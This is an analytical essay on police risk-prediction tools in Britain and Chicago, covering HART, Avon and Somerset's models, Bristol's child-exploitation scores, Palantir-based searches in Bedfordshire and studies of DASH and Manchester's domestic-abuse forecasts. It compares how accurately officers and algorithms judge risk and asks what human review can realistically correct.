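The officer was supposed to correct such mistakes. Oswald and colleagues stress that HART left custody officers free to choose any option, and that officers would often have information that outweighed its forecast. HART used only Durham's own records, so it could not take account of a violent history elsewhere in the country. In seven of the nine cases Urwin examined in detail, the police had relevant information that HART lacked, such as a fuller criminal record or a warning marker for violence or mental illness.

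This freedom is hard to reconcile with a rule that barred high-risk suspects from Checkpoint. Unless officers could treat a "high risk" forecast as only advice and set it aside, the model determined the most important part of the decision, whatever discretion they kept over bail or charge.

### Officers and model on the same suspects

Durham asked custody officers to make their own forecasts while HART's were hidden, which meant they could not copy the model's answers. The officers answered yes or no to whether the suspect would be arrested again in the force's area within two years, and whether any of the new offences would be serious.

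Urwin compared the bands chosen by HART and by officers in 888 cases from September to November 2016. They matched in 56% of cases. Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because both chose "moderate" more than half the time. If each had assigned bands at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed in about 45% of cases. In a later count, Oswald and colleagues found almost the same rate of agreement, 55.5%.

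HART and the officers disagreed most about which suspects were high risk. HART rated about 134 of the 888 suspects high risk. Officers agreed on only 14 of those, rating most of the others moderate and 18 low. They also rated 43 suspects high risk whom HART rated lower.

Urwin suspects that officers avoided both extremes because they feared making a serious mistake in either direction. A simpler explanation may be that "moderate" was a reasonable guess when an officer was unsure, since it was the most common outcome in 2013. Officers did seem to underuse the high band, putting 6% of suspects in it, while serious offences had followed 12% of events in 2013. HART overused it, at 15%, as its designers intended. The sample excludes juveniles and the roughly one-fifth of required forecasts that officers skipped.

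Agreement between HART and the officers doesn't show which was right, so Barnes followed people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017 for two years. According to Thompson, HART's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and the officers' 52.2%. Thompson does not report the number of cases, so readers cannot tell whether the gap of 1.6 percentage points is more than chance. Neither HART nor the officers did much better than someone who always answered "moderate", who would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. Fair Trials calls 53.8% "no better than a guess, or flipping a coin", but a coin flip is a worse comparison because HART chose between three bands.

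The difference was clearer in the low band. When HART forecast low risk, it was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for officers. So about a third of the people officers rated low risk went on to offend.

Thompson also reports that HART identified 89.8% of later serious offenders as high risk, and officers 81.2%. This can hardly be correct as worded. If officers rated only 6% of suspects high risk and about 12% committed serious offences, officers could have identified little more than half of the serious offenders. The percentages more likely include offenders rated moderate risk as well as those rated high. If so, officers rated nearly one in five later serious offenders low risk, and HART about one in ten.

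Barnes concluded that HART did noticeably better than the officers but that human judgement was "clearly worth listening to". His results give some support to both conclusions. HART was better at ruling people out, but overall the two were almost level, and they often disagreed about individuals. In principle, an officer and a model that make different mistakes can correct each other. But this might not happen once officers could see the forecast, and Urwin thought that some officers might show selective adherence.

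### Postcodes and police attention

The most heated dispute was over the model's inputs. Durham bought postcode profiles from the data company Experian, with labels such as "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers". Fair Trials calls the profiles racist and says they fed crude stereotypes into decisions about prosecution. The developers had defended the use of postcodes years earlier, in a submission to Parliament that the BBC quoted in 2017, arguing that a person's postcode had "no direct impact" on the result because the model combined it with all the other facts in thousands of ways.

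That defence is weak because a fact that matters only in combination with others can still move a suspect from one band to another, especially when two votes separate the bands. Urwin found that forecasts varied significantly between postcodes, but this doesn't prove that the postcode itself caused the variation, since people in some areas may have longer records. A direct test would be to run the same suspects through the model with and without the postcode data and count how many changed band.

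In a 2017 study quoted by Fair Trials, HART's developers warned that if police focused on high-risk postcodes, police would make more arrests there, and those arrests would make the same postcodes look riskier in the next version of the model. The force later altered HART amid concerns that it could discriminate against people from poorer areas.

The count of intelligence reports has attracted less criticism but raises a similar problem. HART counted the reports on a suspect regardless of their reliability. Suspects forecast as high risk had 71 reports on average, compared with fewer than two for those forecast as low risk. An officer who sees a high-risk forecast and recalls that there is a lot of intelligence on the suspect may count the same evidence twice, because the forecast already takes those reports into account.

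### A licence to experiment

UK public bodies generally have to show that an interference with someone's rights is proportionate to its aim, which is difficult when police use a tool on real suspects before its benefits are proven. Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes propose an "experimental" form of proportionality that would allow police to use an unproven algorithm in a controlled way and for a limited time, to find out whether it improves decisions.

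Oswald and colleagues attach conditions to this. With their checklist, ALGO-CARE, a force first considers whether the tool is only advisory and whether an officer keeps real discretion. The force also considers whether it can justify the tool's rates of false positives and false negatives, and how it tells people that an algorithm played a part in their case. Oswald and colleagues would bar algorithms from influencing some decisions, such as those that may affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

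The proposal is sensible, although two of its four authors had a stake in HART. It depends, however, on the experiment producing an answer. The experiment planned for Durham was well designed. According to the BBC, officers would see the forecast in a random selection of cases, so that researchers could compare their decisions with and without it. This would have shown whether officers deferred to HART, ignored it or used it well. No results appear to be public.

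Fair Trials obtained figures showing that HART made more than 22,000 assessments of about 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, and that 3,292 of those assessments rated the person high risk. Fair Trials infers that the people rated high risk were probably prosecuted instead of being offered rehabilitation. However, some of those ratings date from the period when officers could not see them. Durham has not released how many people it sent to Checkpoint or charged after an assessment.

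## What happens when a tool selects people from a whole region's records?

VioGén rates a woman who has already come to the police, and HART rated suspects already in custody, so in both cases officers knew of the person before the software produced a rating. Some forces also use software to search or rank everyone in their records, and its output then determines whom an officer considers at all.

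This limits what human review can achieve. As in the earlier 1,000-case example, an officer who reviews a list of flagged people can remove false positives but never opens the files of those the tool ranked too low. Each person the officer wrongly removes becomes another false negative, so review can lower the tool's recall but not raise it. Someone the tool missed may still come to police attention through a 999 call or a worried teacher, but only if somebody else notices the danger.

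### Avon and Somerset's 23 models

Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, built at least 23 predictive models, including some that estimated who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. The force also designed an Offender Management App to hold data on about 300,000 people. Wilding and Burgess reported this in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (2026), using hundreds of pages of documents released under records requests.

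WIRED magazine carried out the investigation with Liberty Investigates, a newsroom that belongs to the campaign group Liberty. Liberty is not neutral, because it had some early involvement in a possible legal challenge to the programme and supports the case of John Pegram, a Bristol police-accountability campaigner who wants the force to delete his data and scrap the app. The article discloses this, and its most damaging numbers come from the force's own audits.

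According to the latest of those audits, from July 2025, the app's model flags one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not offend. If 300 people went on to offend, the app would flag 100 of them and miss 200. It would also flag about 33 people who do not offend, making about 133 flags in all. The table shows what an officer could do with those flags.

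| | Offenders on the list | Others on the list | Offenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app alone | 100 | 33 | 200 |
| An officer removes every wrong flag and no others | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| An officer removes half the wrong flags, but also one in ten of the right ones | 90 | about 17 | 210 |

Even a perfect reviewer would leave 200 of the app's 233 errors uncorrected. The force could lower the score at which the app flags people, which would flag more offenders but give officers more names to check.

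The true recall may well be lower than one in three. An audit can only count offenders whom the police have identified, and police are more likely to catch people they are already watching. The app also doesn't score everyone it has a profile on. The force told Pegram that he had a profile but no score, because nothing had linked him to an offence in the past two years. If the audit left out people like him, it also left out any of them who went on to offend.

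WIRED gave Eticas, the firm that audited VioGén from outside, more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the force's models, covering 2017 to 2024. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by a burglary model went on to offend. Burglary has a low base rate, which makes this figure less damning. Eticas also found sharp shifts in the performance of several models, which are harder to excuse.

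The force replied that it had never deployed some of the models, including the one for burglary. It said the audits had continued because they were automated and drew on an old file that nobody had deleted. If the burglary model was never deployed, its errors affected no one, but outsiders can't tell how many of the other poor results came from models that officers used.

The force says that a police expert on the subject reviews each model before officers use it, and that it updates or turns off models that perform badly. It says it is now also looking for an independent party to review them. The force declined to be interviewed, but as evidence on bias it supplied a screenshot from an app showing no significant difference between the average scores of white people and people of colour. Eticas correctly objected that this does not test for discrimination. Two groups can have the same average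 score even if the model wrongly flags members of one group far more often. In its published replies, the force does not explain what an officer must check before acting on a high score.

### The children who dropped off Bristol's list

Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database in 2016. It has held records on nearly half a million people, with information on police intelligence, housing status, mental health and free school meals. It was meant to help people who work with families see signs of trouble that no single agency could see. For example, a school might know that a child's absences were increasing, while the police knew that the child had just witnessed domestic abuse.

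A police data scientist then built models on top of it. One was meant to find children at risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's provided anonymised data on 1,000 children who had suffered sexual abuse, and the model looked for others with similar characteristics. It also checked whether a child had social connections to likely exploiters or to other vulnerable people. Persistent absence from school and mental health concerns raised the score. A second model, introduced in 2019, covered criminal exploitation, in which offenders use children to commit crimes. It drew on facts such as rent arrears. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that such variables can be proxies for poverty.

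Gary Davies, who led the joint team, recalls that at first, social workers already knew most of the children with the highest scores. This made the models less useful, but their results at least agreed with what professionals knew.

Later the results became much worse. Officials wanted to score children in the same way across the whole police area, which covers five councils. When talks to get data from the other four councils stalled, the police stopped using Bristol's data and relied on their own. Police records show who has been a victim or a suspect. A girl who has started missing school and whose family is behind with the rent does not appear in them unless she has also come to police attention. The tool therefore no longer had the facts that had raised the scores of children like her.

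The missing data cannot explain everything, though. One member of staff complained in an email that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored below people who had committed burglaries. The police should have had both facts in their own records, so the model was probably also weighting them wrongly. Nobody can now check this, because the non-profit Social Finance could not find the source code or a list of the variables when it reviewed the database for Bristol and Somerset councils in 2023.

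Council staff told Social Finance that the lists left out children who should have been on them. They noticed only because they knew those children from their work. An officer at police headquarters who read the same lists without that knowledge would have had no reason to suspect that they were incomplete.

Wilding and Burgess quote several staff from the review. One used to go through the 30 names on a list, emailing colleagues and checking details, but gave up because it took so much time. Another would not mention the scores in meetings because they might be wrong. A third felt uneasy about using numbers whose origin nobody could explain. The staff checked the tool, found that it was often wrong and sensibly stopped using it, so this isn't algorithm aversion.

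But the scores still had some influence even when people ignored them. One worker said that girls who were being criminally exploited "don't come up, we don't talk about them". A list can affect whom people discuss at a meeting even if they distrust it. This weakens Davies' argument that the models can have had little effect because his staff never relied on them. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project, believes that the scores seriously affected some young people. Neither claim can be proved without records of how people used the scores.

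Social Finance called the risk scores the "weakest element" of the project. It was more positive about the database itself, which helped child protection staff and could lead to quicker responses. This difference makes sense because a social worker who looks up a family has already decided that the family needs attention, and can check the records against what the family says. When a tool ranks people, the software makes the initial decision about who needs attention.

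The council had stopped using both exploitation models by June 2023. It still uses a model to predict which young people will end up out of education, employment and training, and says that analytics has never replaced professional judgement.

### How officers read a score

Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, gives a closer view of how police work with a ranked list. In 2018 he interviewed seven officers and staff at a mid-sized English force, which he does not name, about software he calls DataVis. It scored every suspect and convicted offender in the force's database. The score was the product of two numbers:

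score = risk of reoffending × harm

A decision tree estimated a person's risk of reoffending from the number, type and timing of their offences over the past two years. The software measured harm by adding up a fixed value for every offence on their record, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. Suppose one man has ten burglaries on his record and a 50% risk of reoffending, and another has one murder and a 5% risk. Multiplying risk by harm gives the burglar a score of 200 (0.5 × 400) and the murderer a score of 5 (0.05 × 100). The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the designers valued each crime and on their decision to add the values up.

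Officers filtered the list before working through it, for instance by area, by age or by who was about to leave custody. They already knew most of the people at the top. When they did not know someone, they opened the case files, which were on the same platform, to find out what had raised the person's score.

Officers caught some errors by reading people's files. One woman appeared on a "most wanted" list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 other people, in a murder inquiry. They never charged her, and officers took her off the list after reading her file. The designers had meant to count only convictions and cases still before the courts, so her arrest should not have raised her score. An offender manager said that a single tick box determined whether someone was recorded as a suspect or a witness.

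The score also revealed risks that officers had missed, and in one case the software and the officers worked together as intended. A neighbour reported a threat between two brothers, and the officers who attended saw no great danger. The software found old records that those officers had not seen, and the incident later received a very high score. When a colleague looked into it, one brother's history suggested that he might well take a knife and stab the other. The force then put much stricter safeguards in place.

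Gaps in what the tool showed were harder to deal with. A detective chief inspector described a woman who received threats through the post, then found dead animals left for her, and was eventually stabbed. DataVis did not clearly show the danger, because events moved fast and there was no relevant history. Officers kept track of worrying cases themselves, but this safeguard works only for people they have already come across.

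Officers also worried about being blamed. A chief inspector feared that after a future tragedy, someone would find a high score on the system and ask why he had not acted. Marciniak concludes that officers had to justify any decision to ignore a score, even though no rule made them follow it. Officers face more pressure to act on a high score than to question a low one, because ignoring a high score leaves a record that can be used against them later, whereas an officer who overlooks someone with a low score can point to the software.

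Even when the tool flagged the right person, officers still had to decide what to do next. The chief inspector's list changed every few weeks, but working with one person took three to six months. There was no policy on whom to drop, so he went by "gut instinct" and tried to manage the top one or two. Because social services had also lost funding, officers sometimes turned to court orders that banned people from certain places. People who broke these orders could be sent to prison.

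These findings are limited because a manager at the force picked the interviewees from a list of keen users, and Marciniak asked them about their decisions but did not watch them make any. Less enthusiastic officers may have ignored the scores or followed them without opening the files. Even the keen users knew only in general terms how the software produced a score, although the platform included a spreadsheet that explained it.

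### Chicago's list of likely victims and shooters

Chicago's police had already faced the problem of what to do with the names. In a 2013 pilot, they drew up a Strategic Subject List of the 426 people they considered most likely to be involved in gun violence and passed the names to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action.

Three RAND researchers, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). Chicago had not chosen people for the list at random, so the researchers compared those on it with statistically similar people who were not. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. The pilot also had no visible effect on the city's homicide trend.

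This matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the two groups. Still, the result is a serious warning, because a list meant partly to protect people seems to have led mainly to arrests. Chicago no longer uses the list, and Marciniak counts it among several such tools that police abandoned because they raised civil rights concerns, performed poorly or were hard to maintain.

### Bedfordshire's searches for partners and children at risk

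Several British police forces already use predictive analytics, including to manage domestic abuse risk, according to *Police.AI*, an article from the defence and security think tank RUSI. Bedfordshire Police has been unusually open about a related kind of tool, Nectar, which runs on software from the US company Palantir. It connects dozens of police databases and searches them together. *Fighting crime with code* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the force was using AI to help prevent domestic abuse and child exploitation.

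The domestic abuse tool supports Clare's Law, under which police can warn someone that a current or former partner has a history of violence. A person can ask for this information, or the police can offer it. Bedfordshire's dashboard constantly searches for people who may need a warning. The chief constable, Trevor Rodenhurst, said in The Spectator's *Meet Britain’s new RoboCops* (2025) that it identified 70 people to contact as soon as staff switched it on.

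Rodenhurst says a human still makes every decision, and that an officer who wants to act must first review the case files and be sure the system is right. The force told Wilding, Clugston and Milmo more broadly, in *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled by police*, that an officer or staff member checks the quality of everything. In The Jewish Chronicle's *Tech giant targeted by anti-Israel activists helps to combat domestic abuse*, Tom Watson, a Palantir executive and former deputy leader of the Labour Party, said a human always makes the decision to disclose.

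This kind of review can work well for Clare's Law. The alert concerns violence already on record, so an officer can read the file to see what happened. The officer can also find out whether the couple are still together. An officer cannot confirm a forecast from a file in the same way. But the search cannot find a partner whose name was never given to the police, and an officer who reviews only the alerts will not notice the omission.

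Watson said the software had cut the time for checks that people request by 85% and doubled the number of checks that police start themselves. The force also told Computer Weekly that disclosures had trebled (*Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*). These gains are plausible if officers used to search each database separately. Saving search time is welcome, but the review that Rodenhurst describes would be weaker if officers also spent less time reading the files.

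Less is publicly known about the child protection tool. A Palantir spokesman told Wilding and Milmo (*UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*) that within eight days of launch the software had helped the force find over 120 young people who might be facing abuse or exploitation. Watson later cited a force figure of 59% more "safeguarding opportunities" for children. Neither figure shows how many of those children were at risk, how many the tool missed, or what anyone did for them. The Bristol models also produced names, so a count of names cannot show that the newer tool is better.

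Palantir says it does not do predictive policing. That fairly describes a search for past violence, but it fits the child protection work less well, since Watson described children "at risk of falling victim to violence". A force document that Wilding and Milmo obtained also describes profiles of people "about to commit a criminal offence".

Officers can also type questions into the dashboard and get answers, as with ChatGPT. Such systems sometimes invent information. When The Spectator's reporter raised this, the force's press officer laughed, unaware that it could happen. Officers who follow Rodenhurst's rule about reading the files should notice an invented record, but they are less likely to notice when the system leaves out a real one, unless they already know it exists.

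The system also covers people who have not been convicted. According to Computer Weekly, one database feeding it held more than 1,000 records in 2025 on people who had not been charged with a crime, and internal memos rated the risk of unnecessary or disproportionate processing as "medium". The tool is nonetheless spreading. Clark reports a five-year contract covering Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire in *Palantir adds three UK police forces to its beat with £10.1M deal*.

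### The Metropolitan Police's monthly hundred

London's Metropolitan Police ranks men by the harm they cause to women and girls. Under its V100 programme, which began in 2023, analysts go through about 60,000 people each month and pick 100 men, and officers choose the tactics, according to UKNIP's *Met Police Cuts Violence Against Women in London by Over Half*. UKNIP mentions "advanced crime data" but does not say how much of the selection is automatic.

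Being selected affects a man far more than a check under Clare's Law does. Police pursue him and may arrest him for a lesser offence that is easier to prove, so that his victims feel safe enough to report more serious ones. A mistaken selection could bring intensive police attention on someone who is much less dangerous than his ranking suggests.

A study led by a University of Pennsylvania professor covered more than 25,000 offenders over nearly two years. Men in the programme caused 54% less harm than predicted, and the reduction was still 50% six months after the police intervened. This is far better than Chicago's result, and if the figure is right, the programme has spared many women serious harm. But police choose men whose recorded harm is unusually high, and some would have offended less afterwards anyway, so the comparison is fair only if the predictions allowed for that. Time in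 custody may also explain part of the fall, which would still protect women but would not mean that the men had changed.

The study measures what happened to the men on the list but not whether the analysts chose the right men. The NCVPP, the national police centre for this work, warns in its *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026) that many victims never report offences, so recorded crime shows only part of the harm. A man whose partner is too frightened to call the police may not be among the 60,000. The same problem would affect a national version. Andy Marsh, who ran Avon and Somerset Police during much of its modelling work and now heads the College of Policing, wants predictive tools to find the 1,000 most dangerous men in England and Wales, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*.

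### Backlogs and language models

The strongest argument for these tools is that without them, nobody may read the files at all. In Devon and Cornwall, the police inspectorate found that about 8,000 domestic abuse notices from late 2025 had not received a second review by a specialist, though attending officers had assessed each one at the time. The force told Ivybridge Today (*Police improve domestic abuse review process*) that it planned a "technological assessment" of the notices still waiting, and would take safeguarding action where the information pointed to high risk.

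It did not say what the technology was. Even a mediocre tool could help if it moved the most dangerous cases to the front and specialists still read the rest. If the force instead counted a low result as the second review, the tool's result would be final for most of the backlog. Specialists could guard against this by reading a random sample of the low-ranked notices, which would also show how many serious cases the tool was missing.

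Much of the relevant information is in free text, which older scoring tools cannot easily use. Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can read it. In August 2026, the Vulnerability & Policing Futures Research Centre published *Using AI to estimate how often UK police encounter vulnerable people*. Sam Relins and Dan Birks of the University of Leeds tested a model on just under 3,000 anonymised incident logs from a UK force, using it to look for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. This was a research project, and no officer acted on the results.

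The model overstated how common all four problems were. It therefore wrongly flagged more logs than it missed for each problem, though it may still have missed some. After human review and statistical correction, the researchers estimated that 23% of incidents showed signs of mental ill health, 8% alcohol dependence, 5% substance misuse and 3% homelessness.

The correction makes the totals more reliable, but it doesn't identify every log the model misclassified. A force could use the corrected figures to decide how many mental health specialists it needs. To decide which people to visit, officers would still have to read the flagged logs and enough of the others to find the people the model missed.

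## Do officers judge risk better or worse than the tools?

The harm done when officers defer to a tool depends on who is usually right when they disagree. Suppose officers change a tool's result in 50 of 1,000 cases. If 30 of the changes correct an error and 20 introduce one, the changes remove ten errors overall. If the numbers are reversed, they add ten. (This assumes all errors are equally serious, which they rarely are.) So if the tool is usually right when they disagree, automation bias does little harm, and an officer who often overrides the tool may do more harm than one who never does.

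In Durham, HART and the custody officers were almost equally accurate overall. Domestic abuse is a better test, because researchers have compared officers' risk grades with later police records in tens of thousands of cases.

### DASH and the officer's grade

Chief police officers accredited DASH, the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence checklist, in 2009, and most UK forces adopted it. The attending officer asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether she is very frightened, whether the abuse is getting worse and whether the abuser has ever tried to choke her. The officer then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. Guidance suggested that 14 "yes" answers should normally mean high risk, but allowed for professional judgement. In some forces a specialist sets or reviews the grade.

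The grade largely determines who gets specialist help, but forces graded cases very differently. According to inspection figures from 2014, ten of the 28 forces with data graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% as high risk. Differences in the danger victims faced can hardly explain so wide a gap.

In *Dashing Hopes?*, Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) tested the grades in a large metropolitan force. Their main sample was 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners who had not come to the force's attention together in the previous two years. They looked for serious harm to the same victim within a year, defined as a criminal charge for a violent or sexual offence at least as severe as assault with injury.

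Serious harm followed in 5.6% of cases, or about 2,300. Officers had graded only about 130 of these as high risk, a recall of 5.7%. The grades also did little to separate dangerous cases from the rest. Serious harm followed about 5% of cases graded standard, 7.5% of those graded medium and 9% of those graded high (calculated from the published figures). The AUC for the grades was 0.544, where 0.5 is chance.

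Officers gave most weight to the victim's fear and to whether she said the abuse was getting worse, but neither predicted serious harm well. The abuser's criminal record and problems with drink, drugs or mental health were somewhat better predictors. However, weighing the answers differently would not have helped much. When Turner and colleagues fitted a statistical formula to the same answers, its AUC was only 0.596. More complex machine-learning models were at most very slightly better.

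Much of the problem was probably the answers on the form. One question asks whether the abuser has been in trouble with the police. When the answer was "no", the force's own records contradicted it 52% of the time. Officers could have corrected this by checking those records, as policy required. Victims may also say little to a stranger in uniform shortly after an attack. Officers who graded risk more accurately also recorded more informative answers, perhaps because they were better at talking to victims.

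Evidence on how well DASH predicts deadly violence is mixed. Earlier studies cited by Turner and colleagues found that DASH grades predicted homicide poorly, but another comparison, based on about 25,000 incidents, found DASH moderately good at identifying cases that led to deadly violence.

### Replacing the form

The College of Policing introduced DARA, the 18-question form described earlier, in 2022. It was meant to make coercive control easier to identify, according to Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks for domestic abuse*. The BBC found through an information request that more than half of forces still used DASH, and Research in Practice, an organisation that summarises evidence for social care, says DASH is still the most common tool.

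Better questions about control could help officers recognise controlling abuse, which they often miss. But DARA still relies on an interview with the victim at a stressful moment and leaves the grade to the officer. Whichever form they use, forces could fix one of DASH's clearest faults by making sure someone checks the abuser's record before setting the grade.

### What police records added in Manchester

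Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, compared officers' grades with predictions from formulas that used police records. They studied 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police between 2014 and 2018 about abuse between a man and a woman who were current or former partners. The formulas predicted whether the same couple would have another reported incident within a year, involving a sexual offence or violence with injury. This happened after 11.8% of calls.

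The researchers built the formulas on 90% of the couples and tested them on the other 10%, who accounted for 16,203 calls. Another violent incident followed 1,917 of those calls. The table compares officers with three of the formulas, each set to flag roughly the same share of calls as officers graded high.

| Basis of the flag | Calls flagged | Violent repeats caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
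| Officer's "high" grade | 1,380 | 215 | 11% | 16% |
| Formula using DASH answers and the officer's grade | 1,238 | 297 | 15% | 24% |
| Formula using two years of police records | 1,331 | 450 | 23% | 34% |
| Formula using all of these | 1,339 | 483 | 25% | 36% |

Using police records alone, the formula identified more than twice as many cases of repeat violence as officers did, without flagging more calls. The records covered both partners and included earlier domestic abuse calls, violence and other offences. These records account for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from 215 to 483. When Grogger and colleagues used random forests instead, adding the DASH answers to the records did not improve the results for the same number of flagged calls. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, also found that DASH answers added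 almost nothing to their model. The model's accuracy varied between ethnic and socioeconomic groups, but it was more accurate than officers' grades for every group.

Some published figures overstate the gap in Manchester. Grogger and colleagues give an AUC of 0.515 for officers and 0.68 for the records formula. But the officers' figure comes from a single division between high and lower risk, while the formula's comes from its full ranking of calls. If the formula were judged only on the calls it flagged in the table, its AUC would be about 0.59, and its lead over officers would be less than half as large.

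The formula also missed more than three-quarters of the violent repeats. It could catch more by flagging more calls. When the researchers weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, a random forest using police records missed 587 violent repeats, compared with 1,702 for officers. However, it flagged 45% of all domestic abuse calls, more than any force could take to a multi-agency conference, and 82% of those flags were false alarms.

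Grogger and colleagues therefore suggest using the formula to prioritise calls as they come in, then applying a more discriminating assessment to those it flags. They compare this to cancer screening, where a cheap first test decides who gets a more expensive one. The plan is sensible, but it depends on a second test they did not have. When they tried the DASH answers as the second test, the model picked out very few cases.

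Officers also had little chance to improve. They had to weigh 27 answers, some of which were related to risk in unexpected ways. For instance, conflict over child contact was associated with a lower risk of reported violence once the formula accounted for the other answers. No officer in the data handled more than 282 of these calls, and many handled far fewer. Officers may also never have learned the outcomes of the calls they graded, whereas the formulas were fitted to the known outcomes of nearly 150,000 calls.

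### Tools and unaided judgement more widely

The Manchester result fits the wider research on predicting crime. In 2025, Viljoen and Goossens published a meta-analysis of 31 studies that directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general reoffending significantly better than unstructured judgement did. This held across populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

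This evidence strongly supports scored tools over unaided judgement. It applies less to DASH or DARA, because neither produces a score that replaces the officer's grade. It also does not show how accurate a professional would be after seeing a tool's score.

A tool can also beat unaided judgement without being very accurate. Burghart's *Risk assessment at the policing stage* summarises a meta-analysis of 29 studies of tools used by police. The average AUC was 0.67, and tools for partner violence did worst, at 0.64. Studies led by a tool's developers reported notably better results than independent studies did. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in studies of tools used by courts. Forces should therefore be wary of a developer's own figures when they decide how far officers should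 trust a tool.

The best-known evidence on the other side is a 2018 experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked ordinary people to predict reoffending from short descriptions of real US defendants. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in the American justice system. Dressel and Farid also showed that a simple formula using only age and criminal history did nearly as well as COMPAS, which could draw on more than 130 items.

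Kent and colleagues go too far when they cite critiques by Holsinger and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues to dismiss Dressel and Farid's experiment as largely invalid. Lin's group repeated the experiment in 2020 under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But they also found that algorithms did better than people on other sets of cases, and that the gap was widest when people were not told after each prediction whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid had given their participants this feedback. Police officers rarely get it so quickly, if at all, so their situation is closer to the conditions in which the algorithms did better.

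The finding about the simple formula has held up better, and it is consistent with the Manchester study. A few reliable facts from official records can be more useful than a long questionnaire.

### The case for an imperfect tool

Kent and colleagues argue that using an imperfect tool is often better than using none. Police cannot avoid assessing risk, because they have to decide whom to protect or detain. The alternative to a tool is unaided human judgement, which is also biased and inconsistent, though critics of algorithms often forget this. If a tool is even slightly more accurate, fair and reliable than unaided judgement, it is the better choice despite its faults. Its errors are also easier to measure than a person's.

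The Manchester figures support this argument well. If a force can support only a fixed number of victims, and a formula finds twice as many of those who will be attacked again, refusing to use it leaves more people unprotected. Kent and colleagues also want independent evaluation before a force relies on a tool, and they warn that many forces have few or no staff who can tell when one has stopped working.

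However, researchers need to compare officers with each tool separately. Officers who used DASH graded cases only slightly better than chance. Neither Turner's study nor Grogger's included officers working without a form, so they cannot show whether DASH improved officers' judgments. A national evaluation of the Active Risk Management System, the tool for managing sex offenders, found that it had not fully delivered its intended benefits, partly because it took so much time and forces trained their officers differently.

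The tools' advantage in measurability is also smaller than it sounds. Researchers in these studies could measure how often officers were wrong because the officers had recorded a grade in each case. A force can check its officers in the same way by asking them to write down their forecasts, whether or not it uses an algorithm.

### Violence the police never hear about

Like Avon and Somerset's audit, these studies could count only incidents the police knew about. If a woman graded high risk was attacked and nobody reported it, her grade would look like a false positive. Kent and colleagues point out more generally that a tool's accuracy means its accuracy in predicting recorded outcomes, which also depend on who reports crimes and whom the police choose to pursue.

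This probably gives a formula based on police records an unfair advantage. In Manchester, reported violence followed 7% of couples' first calls but 29% of their eighth or later calls. Many of the couples with repeated calls were no doubt in more danger. But their earlier calls also showed that someone would call the police, so a formula that gives weight to those calls may partly predict who will call again.

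The bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Victims are more likely to report severe attacks, and Kent and colleagues note that good tools can limit the bias when they focus on violent crime. The bias matters more for coercive control, which can do great harm without leading to a recorded assault. An officer who gives a high grade because a woman is terrified and cut off from her family may still be right about the harm.

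The officers were also judging a slightly different risk from the one the researchers measured. A "high" grade means a risk of serious harm, while the Manchester outcome included assaults that caused only grazes or a black eye. The researchers could not use a stricter definition because grievous bodily harm made up only about 1% of cases, too few to predict. Some of the officers' apparent misses may therefore have been cases where they rightly expected no serious harm.

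### When protection works

Victims graded high risk are supposed to get help, which can prevent the predicted harm and make the grade look wrong. Turner and colleagues concluded that this could not explain their result. Officers graded only 3.7% of cases high risk, and about 94% of the victims who later came to serious harm had been graded standard or medium. Even if protection had prevented half of the serious harm in the high-risk group, the officers' recall would have been only about 11%.

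The same assumption makes more difference in Manchester. If protection had prevented half of the violent repeats among the 1,380 calls that officers graded high, there would have been 430 without it instead of 215. The officers' precision would then have been 31% and their recall 20%, not far below the records formula's 34% and 23%. The formula's figures would also have risen, because it must have flagged some of the same calls.

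Grogger and colleagues checked for this problem by removing the calls graded high and rebuilding the formulas. The results were similar, so protection had not distorted the formulas much. But this test cannot show whether protection had made the officers look worse at judging risk than they were.

The assumption that police action halves later violence is generous. In a smaller set of cases from another force, accounting for what police did after the call did not change how well models predicted. Research elsewhere suggests that police action has only a modest effect on later abuse. The Manchester officers probably judged risk somewhat better than their measured results, but they still missed most of the victims.

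### What only the officer knows

A person can be worse than a formula on average and still be right to overrule it in particular cases. Suppose that in 80 of the 16,203 Manchester test calls, an officer knew of a specific threat that appeared in no record, and that half of those threats would have led to violence. If the formula had flagged none of these calls, acting on all 80 threats would protect 40 more people but raise recall across all the test calls by only about two percentage points.

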